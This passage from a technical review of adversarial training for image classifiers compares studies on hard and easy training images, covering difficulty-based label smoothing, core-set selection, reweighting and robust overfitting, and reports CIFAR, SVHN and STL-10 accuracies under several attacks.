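This may explain a disagreement with Liu and colleagues, who added training images in order of difficulty, easiest first. Their networks kept improving as harder images were added, provided that training stopped at the right time. Liu and colleagues balanced the subsets in their main experiments across classes, and they left the hard images out from the beginning, whereas Lee and colleagues' main pruning runs used every image for the first 90 epochs. Hard images may help early in training and do harm only once the network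 starts to memorise them.

### Softer labels for harder images

Because no single cut-off suits every dataset, Lee and colleagues prefer to keep the hard images and soften their labels. Ordinary label smoothing replaces a target of 100% cat with, for example, 90% cat and a small share for each other class. Their method, difficulty proportional label smoothing (DPLS), gives the true class a target of

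$$\lambda_i = 1 - (1-\lambda)\,s_i,$$

where $s_i$ is the image's difficulty, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, their setting for CIFAR-10, the easiest image keeps a target of 100% and the hardest gets 50%, with the rest split equally among the other nine classes. The method counts errors on the clean images for 90 epochs and applies the new labels from then on, shortly before the learning rate drops.

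The table gives accuracy under A³ at 8/255. The pruned runs leave out the hardest 10%.

| Dataset | Base method | Unchanged | Pruned | Equal smoothing | DPLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain AT | 51.80% | 52.56% | 51.99% | 54.03% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 54.08% | 54.64% | 54.02% | 55.19% |
| CIFAR-100 | Plain AT | 27.36% | 28.05% | 27.67% | 29.33% |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 28.05% | 29.01% | 27.83% | 29.68% |
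| SVHN | Plain AT | 35.20% | 40.87% | 38.44% | 42.01% |
| SVHN | TRADES | 47.46% | 47.79% | 46.37% | 49.05% |
| STL-10 | Plain AT | 33.12% | 33.15% | 32.05% | 34.75% |
| STL-10 | TRADES | 33.16% | 34.91% | 33.99% | 36.06% |

DPLS beat every alternative in all eight rows, by margins that are large for this field, and clean accuracy never fell by more than 0.8 points. The most important comparison is with equal smoothing, because it shows that the benefit comes from matching the smoothing to the difficulty. The tables don't include variation between runs. On SVHN with plain AT, DPLS scored 76.53% under PGD but only 42.01% under A³, which Lee and colleagues recognise as a sign of gradient masking. On CIFAR-10 with plain AT, the five hardest classes improved more than the five easiest, by 3.5 points compared with 1.0.

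One control run reversed the margin curriculum by giving harder images less weight in the loss, while keeping the original labels. Accuracy under A³ rose from 51.80% to 53.2% with plain AT and from 54.08% to 54.88% with TRADES, while clean accuracy fell by about one point in each case. GAIRAT and MAIL-AT, which put more weight on hard images, had lower robust accuracy than plain AT under AutoAttack.

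### Keeping only the easiest images

Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *The Easy Path to Robustness*, go further and discard most of the data. Their method, EasyCore, trains a network once and records the size of the loss gradient with respect to each image at every epoch. A large gradient means a small change to the image could raise the loss quickly. EasyCore keeps the images whose gradients were smallest on average across epochs.

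The largest advertised improvement, 7 points on CIFAR-100, comes from ordinary training without attacks. A network trained on the easiest 60% of images scored 31.88% under attack, compared with 24.45% for one trained on a random 60%. But the perturbation budget in that test was 8/2550, or 0.8 of a colour level, a tenth of the usual size. The result shows that training on easy images gives a somewhat smoother network, but it is not evidence about adversarial training.

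The results with TRADES are more relevant. These are accuracies under 20-step PGD at 8/255, after training at the same budget:

| Images kept | CIFAR-10, easiest | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-100, easiest | CIFAR-100, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28.41% | 23.83% | 11.94% | 7.04% |
| 20% | 38.71% | 36.27% | 19.90% | 14.05% |
| 40% | 44.50% | 42.46% | 23.52% | 19.15% |
| 60% | 48.01% | 46.27% | 25.53% | 22.40% |

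Easy images gave the highest robust accuracy at every subset size, usually with better clean accuracy too. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, however, random images did better when 40% of the images were kept. Ramesh and colleagues did not use AutoAttack, and they compare subsets only with each other. Robust accuracy was still rising with the number of images at 60%, so the table is evidence about which images to keep when one can't use them all, but it doesn't show that discarding 40% is better than using the full dataset.

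Losch and colleagues, who did test with AutoAttack, found the reverse, as attacking only the easiest images worked much worse than attacking random ones. Their networks still trained on clean versions of the unattacked images, while EasyCore removes images altogether. An image that is too hard to learn under attack may do no harm if the network trains only on its clean version.

### Different images for accuracy and for robustness

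Ge, Li and colleagues tested this idea in *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training* by changing the weights of the two parts of the TRADES loss one at a time. They ranked CIFAR-10 images by a running average of the probability that the network gives the true class under attack. From epoch 50, when the learning rate dropped, they changed one weight for either the 30% of images with the lowest averages or the 30% with the highest.

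- Raising the weight of the clean cross-entropy on the hard images from 1 to 1.5 clearly improved clean accuracy but caused severe robust overfitting. On the easy images, the same change had little effect.
- Lowering the weight of the robustness penalty on the hard images from 6 to 4 improved clean accuracy and cost little robustness.
- Raising the penalty on the easy images from 6 to 18 improved robustness and cost less clean accuracy than raising it on the hard ones.

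Ge and colleagues conclude that hard images matter mainly for accuracy and easy ones for robustness. They therefore rank images by difficulty and increase the penalty's weight steadily from the hardest to the easiest. MAIL-TRADES does the opposite and, as one would expect from these experiments, its clean accuracy is more than 2 points lower than that of TRADES.

With TRADES, the new weights gave a better trade-off between clean accuracy and accuracy under 20-step PGD. Ge and colleagues report AutoAttack scores only for single-step training, where they varied the attack's step size in the same way. Their version of GradAlign, a single-step method, raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 38.41% to 40.58% and clean accuracy from 75.96% to 76.50%. Their version of FastAT, another single-step method, gained 13 points of clean accuracy but lost 1.7 points under AutoAttack.

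### Evidence that easy images cause overfitting

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, attribute robust overfitting to small-loss images rather than large-loss ones. They trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and left out images whose current loss under attack fell in a chosen range. Robust overfitting disappeared when they left out the small-loss images, but leaving out the large-loss images did not visibly reduce it.

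Liu and colleagues measured difficulty differently from Yu and colleagues, so their results conflict less than they appear to. Liu and colleagues averaged an image's loss over all of training, while Yu and colleagues used its current loss. An image that the network memorises at epoch 110 is hard by the first measure but, from then on, easy by the second. Yu and colleagues also found that most of the overfitting came from images whose loss had become small only after the learning rate dropped. Many of these were presumably harder images that the network had just fitted. Both results are consistent with the view that driving the loss on such images close to zero causes robust overfitting.

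GAIRAT gives almost no weight to images that are still classified correctly under attack, which resembles leaving out images once their loss is small. That may be why its accuracy under PGD fell slightly less than plain AT's between the best and the last checkpoint. Because robust training needs a lot of data, Yu and colleagues keep the small-loss images rather than discard them, and raise their loss by either rescaling it or perturbing the network's parameters. Similarly, using the one-vs-the-rest loss on every example widened the margins of easy images and increased overfitting.

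### Whether these results contradict margin curricula

All five studies evaluate their methods by robustness on test images, while the capacity argument for margin curricula and the argument from the smallest margin concern training images. A curriculum can succeed on the training set by memorising, so the studies' results don't directly conflict with these arguments. The more important difference is which images count as hard in the studies.

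| Study | An image is hard if | Images treated as hard | Near-boundary images among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Its loss under attack is high on average over training | Hardest 20% | Probably few |
| Lee and colleagues | The network often misclassifies it during training | Hardest 10% to 20% | Probably few |
| Ge and colleagues | Its true class has a low average probability under attack | Hardest 30% | Some |
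| Ramesh and colleagues | Its loss has a large average gradient | Hardest 40% to 95% | Many |
| Yu and colleagues | Its loss under attack is high now | Chosen ranges of loss | Depends on the range |

The last column is an estimate, since none of the studies reports robust margins. If a network resists the attack on about half of its training images, the images near the boundary lie around the middle of the ranking, and the hardest 20% have margins well below zero. A count of errors during training gives a middling score to an image that keeps crossing the boundary, and the highest scores to images that the network nearly always gets wrong.

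The results of Liu, Lee and their colleagues are therefore strong evidence against curricula that favour the lowest margins, such as GAIRAT, MAIL-AT and any ordering by robust hinge. They are much weaker evidence against favouring near-boundary images, which determined robust error in the five-example calculation. EasyCore provides some evidence against favouring near-boundary images, because it discards many of them and still beats random selection, but only under PGD and only in small subsets. None of these studies removed or down-weighted the middle of the ranking while keeping both ends.

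### Safeguards

Early stopping has the best support. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and stopped when robust accuracy on them peaked. The network scored 53.1% on test images under PGD, close to the best checkpoint's 53.3%. Without early stopping, weight penalties and two kinds of data augmentation gave final scores between 44.8% and 51.2%. Only extra unlabelled data combined with early stopping did clearly better, at 59.8%. Liu and colleagues' experiment with growing datasets shows that early stopping also lets a network use hard images before it memorises them.

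Capping the weights would limit the damage from any single bad image. The cap has to apply after normalisation, because normalisation can concentrate a batch's weight on one image. Methods with milder weights did better under AutoAttack, which suggests that a cap would help, but no study described here has tested GAIRAT or MAIL-AT with a cap as the only change.

Filtering out suspected label errors is also untested in this setting. The closest experiment is Lee and colleagues' pruning, which removes unusual but correctly labelled images along with the errors. The two are hard to tell apart. When Lee and colleagues trained a network without the 5,000 hardest images, it had 0% robust accuracy on those images, so you can't tell from failure on a held-out image whether its label is wrong. People could check the few hundred lowest-margin images by hand. If that is impractical, softening the labels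 with DPLS is the tested alternative.

A middle band would give the most weight to margins near zero and less to those far on either side. The inverse-margin sampling of Ye and colleagues does this with clean margins, with doubtful results. Liu and colleagues tested something close to it without describing it that way. They weighted each image by $p_y$, the probability of its true class under attack, in order to play down hard images. Cross-entropy already contributes a factor of $1-p_y$, so the image's total influence is proportional to

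$$p_y\,(1-p_y),$$

which is largest at $p_y = 0.5$. With two classes, that is exactly the decision boundary.

The weighting improved robustness in short runs. In a fast version of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.48% to 46.15%. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned an already robust network on extra data for five epochs, it raised AutoAttack accuracy from 55.49% to 56.41%. But when Lee and colleagues used it in a full run of standard adversarial training, accuracy under A³ collapsed from 51.81% to 21.93%, and clean accuracy fell to 25.91%. One possible reason is that images with a low $p_y$ early in training lose their weight before the network learns them. Lee and colleagues' own down-weighting, which used difficulty scores collected over many epochs, did not cause a collapse. A middle band would probably need a similar burn-in, and a minimum weight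 so that no image drops out permanently.
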